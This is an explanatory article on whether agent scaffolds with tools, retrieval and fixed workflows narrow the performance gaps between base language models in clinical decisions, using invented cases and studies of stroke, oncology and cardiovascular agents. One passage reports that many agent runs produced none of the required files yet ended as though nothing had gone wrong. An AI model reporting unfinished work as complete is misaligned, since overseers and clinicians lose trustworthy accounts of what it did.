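# Does an agent scaffold with tools and guidelines make the choice of language model matter less in high-stakes tasks?

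## The claim and the systems it concerns

A language model is a program that continues a written input word by word, using patterns it learned in training from a very large body of text. An agent scaffold, also called a "harness" or "framework" in papers, is the software around the model that lets it work through a task in several steps. It typically includes written instructions, a workflow, a memory of earlier steps, connections to other programs and a search function over stored documents. The model and scaffold together form an agent. The agent's model is called the base model, or "backbone" in many papers, and in most designs the operator can replace it with another.

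Some developers test agents on high-stakes hospital work, such as choosing a cancer treatment or estimating a patient's risk of stroke. Some of them report that the scaffold both improves the answers and narrows the gap between base models that score far apart without it. If this held generally, a hospital could choose its base model for privacy or price and lose little accuracy.

### One patient, with and without a scaffold

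In an invented case, a doctor has just found that a 67-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke by letting clots form in the heart. Anticoagulant drugs lower that risk but make bleeding more likely. To weigh the two, doctors use the CHA2DS2-VASc score, which adds points for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, an earlier stroke, disease of the arteries, age and female sex. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends that doctors offer an anticoagulant at a score of 2 or more and consider one for men who score 1. This man gets one point for his age. His blood pressure is normal and he has no diabetes, but a nine-year-old discharge letter deep in his file records a heart attack, which adds a point and brings his correct score to 2.

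A plain model is the base model with only a prompt. It receives the file and the doctor's question as one piece of text and must, in one pass, find the heart attack in the old letter, recall the score's items from its training, add up the points, recall the NICE threshold and write the advice. A mistake at any step still produces a fluent answer. If the model overlooks the letter, it calculates a score of 1 and makes a weaker recommendation. If NICE has revised the guideline since the model's training ended, the model may apply the old version.

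Such errors are easy to find in practice. In *Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models*, Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar (2025) built agents for CHA2DS2-VASc and for QRISK3, a British calculator of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and put the same questions to the plain models. Asked for the 21 variables in QRISK3, plain GPT-4 left out at least one every time and invented others in nine answers out of ten. It also gave an outdated age range for risk scoring, because NICE had changed its guideline in May 2023 and the model's training data ended in April. The plain model answered 79 of 106 questions correctly on CHA2DS2-VASc, a much simpler score that it had learned in training.

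An agent breaks the same case into steps. The base model first extracts the facts that the score needs from the file. It then calls a tool, which is a program the model can use. Here the tool is a calculator for the score, and the scaffold has already added a short description of it to the model's input. The model writes a structured request that names the calculator and gives the values: age 67, male, earlier heart attack yes, everything else no. The scaffold's software runs the calculator and adds the result, 2, to the model's input. The next step is guideline retrieval. The scaffold searches a stored collection of guidelines, usually by converting the query and every passage into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It adds the nearest passages to the model's input, including the NICE recommendation on anticoagulants. The model then uses the score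 and the recommendation to write its advice, and cites the source. In the agents of Imrie and colleagues, the model decides the order of these steps, alternating between written reasoning about what to do next and tool calls until it can answer.

The arithmetic and the wording of the guideline no longer depend on the base model. A calculator gives the same result for the same values whichever model calls it, and *AgentMD* applies this idea with a library of more than 2,000 published clinical calculators as reusable programs for different language models. But the base model still has to find the heart attack. If it misses the letter, it enters "no" in the request, and the calculator returns 1, the correct result for the wrong input. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, measured how often models make up values, a related fault. Across requests to 157 imaging and biomedical tools,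 5.5% to 19.7% of the calls from agents with locally run language models contained invented content, depending on the setting.

Scaffolds differ a good deal in how much work they leave to the base model. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, describe a system called MedDEx in which the model only fills in the values at the start and writes the treatment plan at the end. In between, ordinary code follows the guideline's decision tree, so identical values always lead to the same branch. In the invented case, such code would apply the threshold of 2. When an agent instead lets the model choose its tools and interpret the guideline, one base model can do better than another at many more steps.

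### What the claim asserts

The claim is that the scores of a set of base models on the same tasks are closer together with the scaffold than without it. The distance between the scores is their spread. Testing the claim requires at least four scores, from two base models each run with and without the scaffold.

People often make two weaker claims alongside this one. The first is that the scaffold raises average accuracy. The second is that it works with more than one base model, meaning that each model does better with it than without it. Neither implies that the differences between models shrink. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose that two base models score 50% and 70% on their own, and that three different scaffolds are available.

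| | Weaker model | Stronger model | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain models | 50% | 70% | 60% | 20 points |
| Scaffold P | 70% | 90% | 80% | 20 points |
| Scaffold Q | 55% | 91% | 73% | 36 points |
| Scaffold R | 80% | 86% | 83% | 6 points |

Each of these scaffolds helps both models, but only R makes the choice of model matter less. With Q, the choice matters more than before, although a developer could truthfully advertise Q as accurate and compatible with either model.

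*ClinicalAgents* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for clinical decisions, makes all three claims and gives figures for each. Its scaffold improved the average score of every base model tested, with the largest relative gain for the weakest. The range between the best and worst models fell from 0.1067 to 0.0777 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper credits the scaffold with "mitigating sensitivity to backbone choice". A narrower range is what the claim properly means, but the effect here is modest. About 73% of the original range remained, and with the scaffold the best model still scored 0.51, compared with 0.43 for the worst.

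Other similar-sounding statements rest on different comparisons. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Multi-Stage Expert-Agent Routing for Complex Clinical Reasoning*, infer from small gaps between base models inside their scaffold that it does not depend heavily on any one of them. Small gaps show that a scaffold narrows differences only if the same models were further apart without it, since models of similar strength will score alike in almost any setup. Zoller, Kalz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, use "reduced variability" to mean that scores vary less from patient to patient with one base model.

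There is also evidence against the claim as a general rule. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (2026), weaker models seemed to gain less from tools than stronger ones, and some did worse with tools than without them. Scaffold Q in the table shows the same pattern. The paper concludes that an agent architecture is a "model-dependent and task-dependent intervention" and should be chosen by experiment for each model. Its explanation is that complex workflows may themselves require a capable model.

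### The oncology agent of 2025

A well-known early result in this field concerns only average accuracy. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) put OpenAI's GPT-4 into a scaffold for cancer care. Its tools included a program that outlines tumors on scans, image classifiers that predict a tumor's genetic features from a microscope slide, a database of cancer mutations and matching drugs, a calculator, and web search. The scaffold also included a library of roughly 6,800 medical documents and clinical scores.

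The agent worked in two stages. GPT-4 first chose and called the tools, sometimes feeding the output of one into another. For one patient, it had the tumor outlined on successive scans and then calculated that the area had grown by a factor of 3.89. The scaffold always required a retrieval stage next. GPT-4 split the question into up to twelve smaller ones, the software fetched the best passages for each, and GPT-4 wrote an answer with citations.

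For the test, the team wrote 20 fictional patient cases, mostly cancers of the digestive system, and listed 109 statements that a complete set of answers should contain, such as a specific combination of drugs. Plain GPT-4 covered 30.3% of the statements, and the agent covered 87.2%. The difference is so large partly because plain GPT-4 lacked information that the agent could get by measuring tumors on scans and testing tissue slides. In some cases plain GPT-4 replied that it could not solve the problem and offered hypothetical answers. The sample is small and the team ran each case only once, but a gap of 57 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

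These results don't show whether the scaffold narrows the gap between models. Testing that requires scores for two models, each with and without the scaffold, and the experiment supplies only GPT-4's. Suppose a weaker base model covers 20% of the statements on its own. If the scaffold lifted it to 85%, the gap to GPT-4 would shrink from about 10 points to about 2. If the scaffold lifted it only to 40%, the gap would grow to 47 points. Both outcomes are compatible with everything Ferber and colleagues measured for GPT-4, and more cases or better graders would not help to decide between them.

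The team did try two other base models on one part of the task, the tool calls. Of the 64 calls that the cases required, GPT-4 completed 87.5%, Llama-3 70B 39.1% and Mixtral 8x7B 7.8%. Llama also invented tumor locations and ran calculations on meaningless values. The team then continued with GPT-4 alone. The models therefore differed greatly inside a scaffold, at a step that everything later depends on. But these figures, too, cannot show whether the scaffold narrows the differences between models, because a plain model makes no tool calls to compare them with. At the end of the methods section, the team nonetheless writes that it expects the results to hold with other state-of-the-art models, but it did not test this. Models that run on local hardware have since become much better at using tools. In the study by Tzanis and Klontzas, the best agent of that kind picked the right tool, or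 correctly declined to use one, for 95.2% of 1,952 requests.

The cardiovascular experiment by Imrie and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o with and without the scaffold. On 127 questions, GPT-4 alone answered 44% correctly and GPT-4o alone 50%. Inside the scaffold, each model missed one question, so the six-point gap disappeared. This agrees with the claim but is weak support for it, because both models came from one company, their scores were close to begin with, and scores above 99% leave almost no room for a difference to appear.

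### Why institutions want to exchange the model

OpenAI no longer offers the oncology agent's base model. Ferber and colleagues used gpt-4-0125-preview, for which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of March 26, 2026, less than ten months after the article appeared. Anyone running the agent today would have to use a different model.

Retirements like this are routine. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but it may retire preview versions with as little as two weeks' notice. GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027, only three months later. A supplier can also change a model without announcing it, which Ferber and colleagues list among the obstacles to reproducing their results. The review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) therefore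 recommends that studies report the model version, the date of access and the settings.

Privacy also limits which models a hospital can use. The strongest models usually run on their suppliers' servers, so a hospital that uses them has to send patient data there. Ferber and colleagues considered GPT-4 unsuitable for real patients under current rules for this reason, and looked to models with downloadable weights, which a hospital can run on its own machines. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, ran every model locally, and their 25 years of records never left the institution. They compared their agent with simpler retrieval systems on five models, and whether the agent was the better choice depended partly on the model. It did better with three, about the same with one,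 and slightly worse with Gemma 4 31B (81.6% agreement with experts against 82.4%).

Price also matters when choosing a base model. Imrie and colleagues estimated that an interaction with their agent costs less than ten cents, but workflows differ widely in how often they call the base model. In one comparison by Lu and colleagues, MedDEx made 2.0 calls per case, while MedAgents, in which several simulated specialists confer, made 20.7, enough for a cheaper base model to save a good deal of money.

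A hospital whose scaffold narrows the differences between models could replace one model with another at less risk, but it would still have to check each replacement. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the outputs before switching. For an agent that recommends anticoagulants or chemotherapy, that means a new round of clinical testing with every replacement.

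## How to measure dependence on the model, and what theory predicts

### Measures of spread

The simplest measure of how much base models' scores differ is the range, which is the best model's score minus the worst model's. The range tends to grow as a study adds models. The standard deviation uses every score, not just the highest and lowest. To calculate it, one squares each score's distance from the average, adds up the squares, divides by the number of models minus one and takes the square root. Three models that score 50%, 65% and 80% have a range of 30 points and a standard deviation of 15 points.

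The spread ratio is the spread with the scaffold divided by the spread without it. A ratio below 1 means that the scaffold narrowed the differences. In the invented table of the previous section, the ratio is 1 for scaffold P, 1.8 for Q and 0.3 for R, and the ranges in *ClinicalAgents* give 0.73. The ratio doesn't show how large the differences are, so it should be reported with the scores. A drop in the range from 40 points to 20 gives a ratio of 0.5, but so does a drop from 2 points to 1, which a hospital would hardly notice.

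Another measure is the slope of the straight line that best fits the models' scores, with each model's plain score on the horizontal axis and its score inside the scaffold on the vertical axis. At a slope of 1, a model that leads by 10 points on its own still leads by about 10 inside the scaffold. At a slope of 0.4, the lead shrinks to about 4 points, and at a slope above 1, it grows.

The slope and the spread ratio can lead to different conclusions. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) explains how slopes, correlations and standard deviations are related. It follows that the slope equals the spread ratio (in standard deviations) times the correlation between plain and agent scores. Suppose the three models with plain scores of 50%, 65% and 80% score 75%, 60% and 90% inside a scaffold. The standard deviation is still 15 points, so the spread ratio is 1, but the correlation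 and the slope are both 0.5. The choice of model matters as much as before, but the plain scores have become a poor guide to it, so the slope alone would wrongly suggest that the scaffold had halved the differences. Random error in the plain scores also flattens the slope.

### Why narrowing is an interaction

Any score in a comparison of models and scaffolds is the sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

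The model effect is a model's average minus the overall mean. The scaffold effect is calculated the same way for each scaffold, with "no scaffold" counted as one of the options. The interaction is what remains of a particular pairing's result after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. The parts for the invented scaffold R are as follows.

| | Overall mean | Model effect | Scaffold effect | Interaction | Score |
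|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, plain | 71.5 | −6.5 | −11.5 | −3.5 | 50 |
| Stronger model, plain | 71.5 | +6.5 | −11.5 | +3.5 | 70 |
| Weaker model, scaffold R | 71.5 | −6.5 | +11.5 | +3.5 | 80 |
| Stronger model, scaffold R | 71.5 | +6.5 | +11.5 | −3.5 | 86 |

Subtracting one model's row from the other's under the same scaffold gives the gap between them, because the overall mean and the scaffold effect cancel. The model effects contribute 13 points in both conditions, and the interaction adds 7 points without the scaffold and subtracts 7 with it, giving gaps of 20 and 6. If the interaction were zero, the gap would be 13 points in both conditions, however much the scaffold raised the average. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the same reasoning to agent leaderboards, where a scaffold effect shifts every model equally and only interactions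 can change the models' relative standing.

An interaction between model and scaffold can also widen the differences between models or change their ranking, so its presence alone does not support the claim that a scaffold makes the choice of model matter less. The measured interaction may also not be a real effect of the pairing. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) points out that when a leaderboard has only one run of each pairing, the interaction term also includes random variation between runs and unrecorded differences, such as a newer version of the scaffold.

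### Other kinds of variation

Some patients are harder to treat, so any agent does better on some cases than on others. A scaffold that makes results more even across patients, as in the study by Zoller and colleagues, may leave the gap between base models unchanged. Two models with the same average score may also fail on different patients, so a hospital that switched between them could exchange one set of mistakes for another. Hardy and colleagues found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score, and changing the model could do the same.

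The same agent can also give different answers to the same case, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Repeated runs show how much the answers vary. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) planned three attempts at every question for each pairing of model and scaffold. His confidence intervals treat attempts at the same question as related.

Finally, the same model's score varies with the scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports software-engineering scores across scaffolds of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% to 77.6% for the much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. These ranges measure dependence on the scaffold. Stronger models may depend on it less, but the two ranges come from different sets of scaffolds, and the second combines two versions of Opus.

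### Percentage points, log-odds and error rates

Whether a scaffold narrows the differences between models can depend on whether scores are compared as percentages or as log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, so they are 1 at a score of 50%, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They have no upper limit, so a difference of one percentage point is larger in log-odds near 100% than near 50%. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%.

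Suppose that a scaffold adds 1.5 to the log-odds of each of three invented models, which multiplies each model's odds by about 4.5.

| | Plain score | Plain log-odds | Log-odds with scaffold | Score with scaffold | Errors per 1,000 cases, plain | Errors per 1,000 cases with scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 50% | 0.00 | 1.50 | 82% | 500 | 182 |
| Middle | 65% | 0.62 | 2.12 | 89% | 350 | 107 |
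| Strongest | 80% | 1.39 | 2.89 | 95% | 200 | 53 |

With the scaffold, the range falls from 30 to 13 percentage points, a spread ratio of 0.43. In log-odds, the range is 1.39 with and without the scaffold, so the spread ratio is 1 and there is no interaction. The relative gap in errors grows, because the weakest model makes 2.5 times as many errors as the strongest without the scaffold and about 3.45 times as many with it. The strongest model gives 1.6 times as many correct answers as the weakest without the scaffold, but only 1.16 times as many with it.

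Medical statistics has the same problem. *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) discusses a 1958 article in which Sheps asked whether to "count the living or the dead", because the ratio between two risks changes with the outcome counted. In psychology, *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) returns to Geoff Loftus's 1978 point that a change of scale can make an interaction disappear if the lines on the graph do not cross. Applied to scaffolds, this means that two patterns hold on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. In one, the scaffold reverses the order of two models. In the other, it raises the weaker model's score and lowers the stronger model's without changing their order. If both models improve and the weaker one gains more points, the narrowing may vanish on another scale.

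Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right scale depends on the decision. In their simulated company, a mentoring program cuts the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect is larger for on-site workers in percentage points, but larger for remote workers in log-odds and as a proportion. To prevent as many resignations as possible, the company should mentor on-site workers.

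A hospital can reason in the same way. Suppose it treats 1,000 patients and every error does equal harm. Without the scaffold, the weakest model in the table causes 300 more errors than the strongest, and with the scaffold it causes about 130 more. The difference in percentage points then measures what the hospital cares about, and the scaffold makes the choice of model matter less, although 130 extra errors may still be far too many. If the hospital instead refuses any system that errs in more than 10% of cases, no model qualifies without the scaffold, so the choice makes no difference. With the scaffold, only the strongest model qualifies, so the choice determines whether the hospital will accept the system.

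Sometimes the gap between models narrows enough to show on every one of these scales. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash on 3,900 questions about what people in described situations believe and want. The models scored 48.8% and 76.1% on their own, and 93.9% and 94.1% in a scaffold that researchers had designed for such questions. The weaker model made 2.1 times as many errors as the stronger one without the scaffold and nearly the same number with it, and the gap in log-odds almost disappeared.

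In the same study, the result was more ambiguous when other language models wrote the scaffolds. The two models being compared then averaged 75.0% and 87.1%. The gap between them shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 27.3 to 12.1 (a spread ratio of 0.44), but by only a third in log-odds (a ratio of 0.67). The two models also ran in different scaffolds, because the models that wrote the scaffolds adapted them to the model inside.

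Real scores give some support to adding model and scaffold effects in log-odds. Bulut held out some pairings of models and scaffolds for coding agents, then predicted their scores from each model's results in other scaffolds and each scaffold's results with other models. His predictions were off by 13.7 points on average when he added the effects in percentage points, and by 7.4 when he added them in log-odds. Part of this difference may come from how he estimated the effects, since the percentage-point method used simple averages and the log-odds method estimated all the effects together. Using the model's average score in other scaffolds as the prediction was about as accurate as the log-odds method, with an average error of 7.2 points.

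### The ceiling effect

A ceiling effect occurs when scores bunch near a test's maximum. Two agents may both answer every question on an easy test correctly, although one would do much better on hard cases. Rohrer and Arslan demonstrate the problem with simulated data in which a variable has the same effect in two groups. Once they cap the outcome, the effect looks weaker in the group closer to the cap, and a standard analysis produces a false interaction. A simulation in *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort*, a study of cognitive test scores, showed that a cap strongly biases the variance. This bias also affects any spread ratio based on capped scores.

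A ceiling could explain why the gap between two models disappeared in the cardiovascular experiment by Imrie and colleagues. It is an unlikely explanation for *ClinicalAgents*, whose best model reached only about half of the maximum score. But the practical ceiling can be below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes or experts disagree about the right treatment.

Models that all score near the ceiling are interchangeable for the hospital's work if the test cases resemble its own patients and almost no errors remain. Theory predicts that the gap between them will reopen on harder cases, so adding some to the test is a good check.

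A floor effect, where scores bunch near zero, can also distort the comparison. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran five scaffolds with four small models on 18 tasks that required the agent to produce files. None of the models could reliably meet the reply format that one scaffold required, so its scores stayed near zero, and the best scaffold's advantage over it appeared to grow with model size. With the largest model, two other scaffolds both had perfect scores on eight tasks, which made the gap between them appear to shrink. Wang and Huang conclude that their experiment cannot settle whether scaffolds help larger models more or less.

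### What would narrow the differences

A tool narrows the gap between models when it replaces a skill in which they differ. In the invented case of the man with atrial fibrillation, the base model must find the relevant facts in the file and then calculate the score. Suppose two models each find the facts in 90% of cases, but one calculates correctly 50% of the time and the other 90%. If these errors are independent, the models get 45% and 81% of the scores right without tools. A calculator raises both to 90%, closing the 36-point gap.

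The same calculator can widen the gap between other models. Suppose that both calculate correctly 60% of the time, but one finds the facts in 60% of cases and the other in 90%. Without the calculator, they get 36% and 54% right. With it, they no longer make arithmetic errors and get 60% and 90% right, so the gap grows from 18 points to 30. Libraries of calculators such as *AgentMD* should therefore narrow the gap between models that differ mainly in arithmetic, but widen it between models that differ mainly in how well they find facts in the file.

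The results of Qian and colleagues fit the first part of this prediction. Scaffolds that answered a larger share of questions with ordinary code tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.72). For the stronger model, 96% of the average gain came from a benchmark whose questions code could answer almost completely. Its average score fell on two of the other three benchmarks, from about 82% to 77% on one and from 98% to 96% on the other, because the added instructions and rules made it miss questions it would have got right alone. A scaffold can therefore also narrow the gap between models by making the stronger one less accurate, which does not help a hospital.

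Qian and colleagues describe a "headroom law" in which models with lower plain scores on a benchmark gained more from the scaffold, with a correlation of 0.75. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the scaffold narrows the gap between models. The gain is the agent score minus the plain score, and the headroom is 100% minus the plain score. A low plain score therefore makes both numbers larger, even if agent scores are unrelated to plain scores.

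Retrieved guidelines should narrow the gap between models when one lacks knowledge that another has. If a newer model learned the current threshold for anticoagulants in training and an older one did not, adding the guideline passage to the input mainly helps the older one. If a guideline appeared after both models' training ended, neither knows it, so retrieval should raise both scores without narrowing the gap. A new gap could even open if one model reads the passage better than the other. This mechanism therefore predicts the most narrowing on questions that only some models answer correctly from memory.

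A fixed workflow narrows the differences between models by preventing omissions. It can require the model to check kidney function before recommending a drug, or keep the task open until every field contains an answer. The weaker model gains more if it would otherwise skip more steps. In the experiment by Wang and Huang, 127 of 357 usable runs produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended as though nothing had gone wrong. With the smallest model, these empty runs accounted for between half and three quarters of the best scaffold's lead over each rival. With the largest of the four models, the best scaffold and its closest rival had no empty runs, and the remaining lead came from the quality of completed work. If workflows narrow the differences by preventing omissions, the narrowing should fade once all the models complete every step without help.

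Part of such an improvement may come only from how answers are formatted. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) notes that similar gains can come from reformatting answers that were already correct or from solving tasks that the agent could not solve before. If a weaker model knows the right drug but names it in a form that the grading program rejects, a formatting rule will narrow the measured gap without changing the treatment. The paper also reports that an 8-billion-parameter model in an improved scaffold beat a 32-billion-parameter model in a basic one on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training.) A scaffold can therefore make up for model size, but testing whether it narrows the gap between the two models would require running the larger one in the improved scaffold too.

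A mathematical argument also supports narrowing. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) consider the task of deciding whether a path through a network leads from a start point to a goal. The model answers only whether one point connects directly to another. The scaffold keeps a list of visited points and queries the model about the next ones until it reaches the goal or no points remain to check. This loop solves the problem for every network. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, a model of fixed depth cannot do so in a single pass, even with a short written chain of reasoning.

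Gai and colleagues then trained models to reproduce a scaffold's results in one pass. On competition mathematics, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 43.6% in a scaffold that called it 85 times. When trained on records of those runs, the same model levelled off near 36% in one pass. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In simpler experiments, an easier task or a longer chain of reasoning also reduced such gaps. Wang and Huang take this theory to predict that scaffolds will help larger models less on tasks those models can handle directly, which would narrow the differences between models. The evidence for this is indirect, because the larger model was not tested inside the scaffold. On tasks that none of the models can do in one pass, the theory gives no reason to expect weaker models to gain more.

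### What would widen the differences

A tool helps only if the model uses it well. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent can have useful tools and information without reliably using them well. The base models that Ferber and colleagues tried in their oncology agent differed greatly in how well they used tools. If stronger models choose tools better, the differences between models should grow with the number of tools available and shrink when the scaffold chooses the tools.

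Long workflows also widen small differences between models. Suppose one model performs each step correctly 95% of the time and another 99%, and any mistake spoils the answer. The models are 4 points apart on a single step, but over 20 steps they finish 36% and 82% of cases correctly, a gap of 46 points. If the stronger model also notices and fixes half of its mistakes, it finishes about 90% correctly. The gap should therefore widen most in scaffolds with many dependent steps and no checks between them.

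A scaffold can supply some of those checks. Starace compared a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls with two more structured scaffolds, one of which has a separate role for reviewing progress. On the harder questions, the structured scaffolds recovered more often from mid-run errors. Recovery therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model, and a good review step could help a weaker model catch up.

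Retrieved guidelines can be long, and the relevant exception may be one sentence in a footnote. Several studies cited by Wang and Huang have documented that models in general do worse as their input grows. If longer input hurts weaker models more, a scaffold that inserts whole guidelines will widen the performance differences between models more than one that inserts only the relevant passage. An experiment could test this by varying the amount of text while keeping the necessary passage in it.

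Starace tested the opposing predictions directly. Before collecting data, he predicted that scaffold choice would affect stronger models less. He ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions requiring web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model, Opus 4.7, gained the most from the structured scaffolds, and its accuracy varied by 28 points between scaffolds. This contradicts his prediction, but the result depends on excluding runs spoiled by a software defect. When he counted those runs as errors, the smallest Claude model's accuracy varied most, by 20 points compared with 14 for Opus. The basic scaffold also had a different set of tools, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to structure.

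*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple scaffold for software agents with a more complex one on ten models, and found that the complex scaffold could make the choice of model matter less or more, depending on the task. It generally helped weaker models more when the task was to repair a reported fault, which follows a fairly fixed procedure. But when the task was to build a whole program, only the newest models consistently did better with the complex scaffold.

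Even on repairs, the complex scaffold's benefit did not decline steadily as models improved. Within the DeepSeek family, it helped the weakest model little, those in the middle more, and the strongest almost not at all, with scores of 34.3% using the complex scaffold and 33.7% using the simple one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must be capable enough to use a complex scaffold, but that a very capable model can solve many of the tasks without it. If that is right, the same scaffold can widen the gap between a weak model and a middling one and narrow the gap between the middling one and the best, so the spread ratio will depend on which models a study includes.

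## Experiments in which clinicians' decisions are the standard

In three studies from the summer of 2026, researchers ran several base models with and without a scaffold and compared the models' treatment advice with doctors' decisions for the same or similar patients. The studies cover acute stroke, blood cancers and breast cancer.

A doctor's decision is a less certain standard than an exam's answer key, because two good hospitals may treat the same patient differently. In the stroke study, two senior clinicians checked the recorded treatments against the guidelines and settled doubtful cases together. The blood cancer study used the decisions of a tumor board, a meeting where specialists from several fields agree on a plan. The breast cancer study relied mainly on the decisions of the oncologist in charge at one private clinic in Brazil, sometimes with advice from a tumor board.

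### Choosing among four stroke treatments

In an ischemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Doctors can dissolve the clot with a drug (thrombolysis), remove it through a catheter (thrombectomy) or give standard medical treatment. The choice depends on the time since symptoms began, the scans and the patient's risk of bleeding. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six base models on this choice and on classifying the cause of the stroke, using 1,937 cases from two hospitals and 144 published case reports.

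In their scaffold, DeepSeek-R1, the largest of the six models, first condenses the patient's record into a structured summary, whichever base model is being tested. The base model then follows four diagnostic steps that neurologists, radiologists and emergency physicians wrote from existing guidelines. The scaffold has no tools and does not search for guidelines. For treatment, the base model must choose one of four answers: thrombolysis, thrombectomy, standard medical treatment, or no ischemic stroke. Without the scaffold, the models read the full record and reply in free text, which an automated grader marks.

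The table gives accuracy in percent over the pooled cases.

| Base model | Treatment, plain | Treatment, scaffold | Gain | Cause, plain | Cause, scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46.4 | 54.1 | 7.7 | 53.0 | 62.3 | 9.3 |
| Baichuan-M1-14B | 57.0 | 69.5 | 12.5 | 62.3 | 65.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.3 | 69.3 | 10.0 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.9 | 73.4 | 13.5 | 64.3 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
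| DeepSeek-R1-671B | 68.5 | 83.0 | 14.5 | 68.0 | 75.8 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.4 | 82.5 | 10.1 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 2.1 |
| Range | 26.0 | 28.9 | | 16.0 | 13.5 | |

On treatment, every model improved, by 11.4 points on average, but the range of scores grew slightly. The spread ratio is 1.11 for the range and 1.16 for the standard deviation, and in log-odds the range grew by 28%. Each score has a confidence interval of about two points on either side, so the widening could be due to chance. The results resemble those of the invented scaffold P, which raised both models' scores equally. The models also kept almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98 between their plain scores and their scores in the scaffold.

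Yan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the scaffold "reduces size-related disparities". They cite the first hospital, where accuracy rose by 25.8% for Baichuan-M1-14B and 23.3% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. These are relative gains, so the same number of points counts as a larger gain when the starting score is lower. Over the pooled cases, the relative gains were 22% for Baichuan and 21% for DeepSeek-R1. In percentage points, Baichuan gained 12.5 and DeepSeek-R1 gained 14.5, so the gap between them grew from 11.5 points to 13.5.

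The small model with the scaffold did slightly better than the large model without it (69.5% against 68.5%), which helps a hospital that cannot run the large model. The large model reached 83.0% with the scaffold, so a hospital able to run it would use both.

Whether the scaffold appears to narrow or widen the differences between models depends on whether the weakest of the six, GPT-OSS-20B, is included. This model gained the least on treatment, and Yan and colleagues describe its outputs as unstable. Without it, the spread ratio for treatment falls from 1.11 to 0.89, which looks like modest narrowing, although the standard deviation hardly changes and the range in log-odds still grows. On the cause of the stroke, GPT-OSS-20B gained the most, and leaving it out raises the ratio from 0.84 to 1.51, so the apparent narrowing becomes widening.

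The ratio also varies between groups of patients. Yan and colleagues give the lowest and highest treatment scores in each group of cases for four representative models, one each from the Baichuan, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families. The gap between them fell from 19.1 to 16.4 points at the first hospital (a ratio of 0.86), rose from 11.1 to 14.2 at the second (1.28) and fell from 13.9 to 8.3 on the published case reports (0.60), of which there are only 144.

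GPT-OSS-20B was also a poor choice in absolute terms. Standard medical treatment was the correct answer in 1,093 of the 2,081 cases, or 53%. A program that always recommended it would have done about as well as GPT-OSS-20B in the scaffold.

Two features of the experiment should have helped narrow the range of accuracy across models. The first is that all the base models received summaries written by DeepSeek-R1, so the weaker ones had help from a stronger one. When Yan and colleagues tested the components separately, the summaries added only 0.6 points to average accuracy on treatment but 4.1 points on the cause of the stroke. The range also shrank only on the cause, as expected if the shared summaries made the models more alike, but this is weak evidence because the result depends on GPT-OSS-20B.

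The other feature is the answer format. Yan and colleagues note that the automated grader may have misjudged vague or contradictory free-text answers. If weaker models write more of these, a fixed list of options will help them most, even if their medical judgment is no better. The list raised treatment scores by 3.8 points on average, but models scored 5.1 points lower on the cause of the stroke with fixed options than with free text. GPT-4o, which the team tested only on the published case reports, improved from 65.3% to 75.0% on treatment in the scaffold but fell from 52.1% to 48.6% on the cause.

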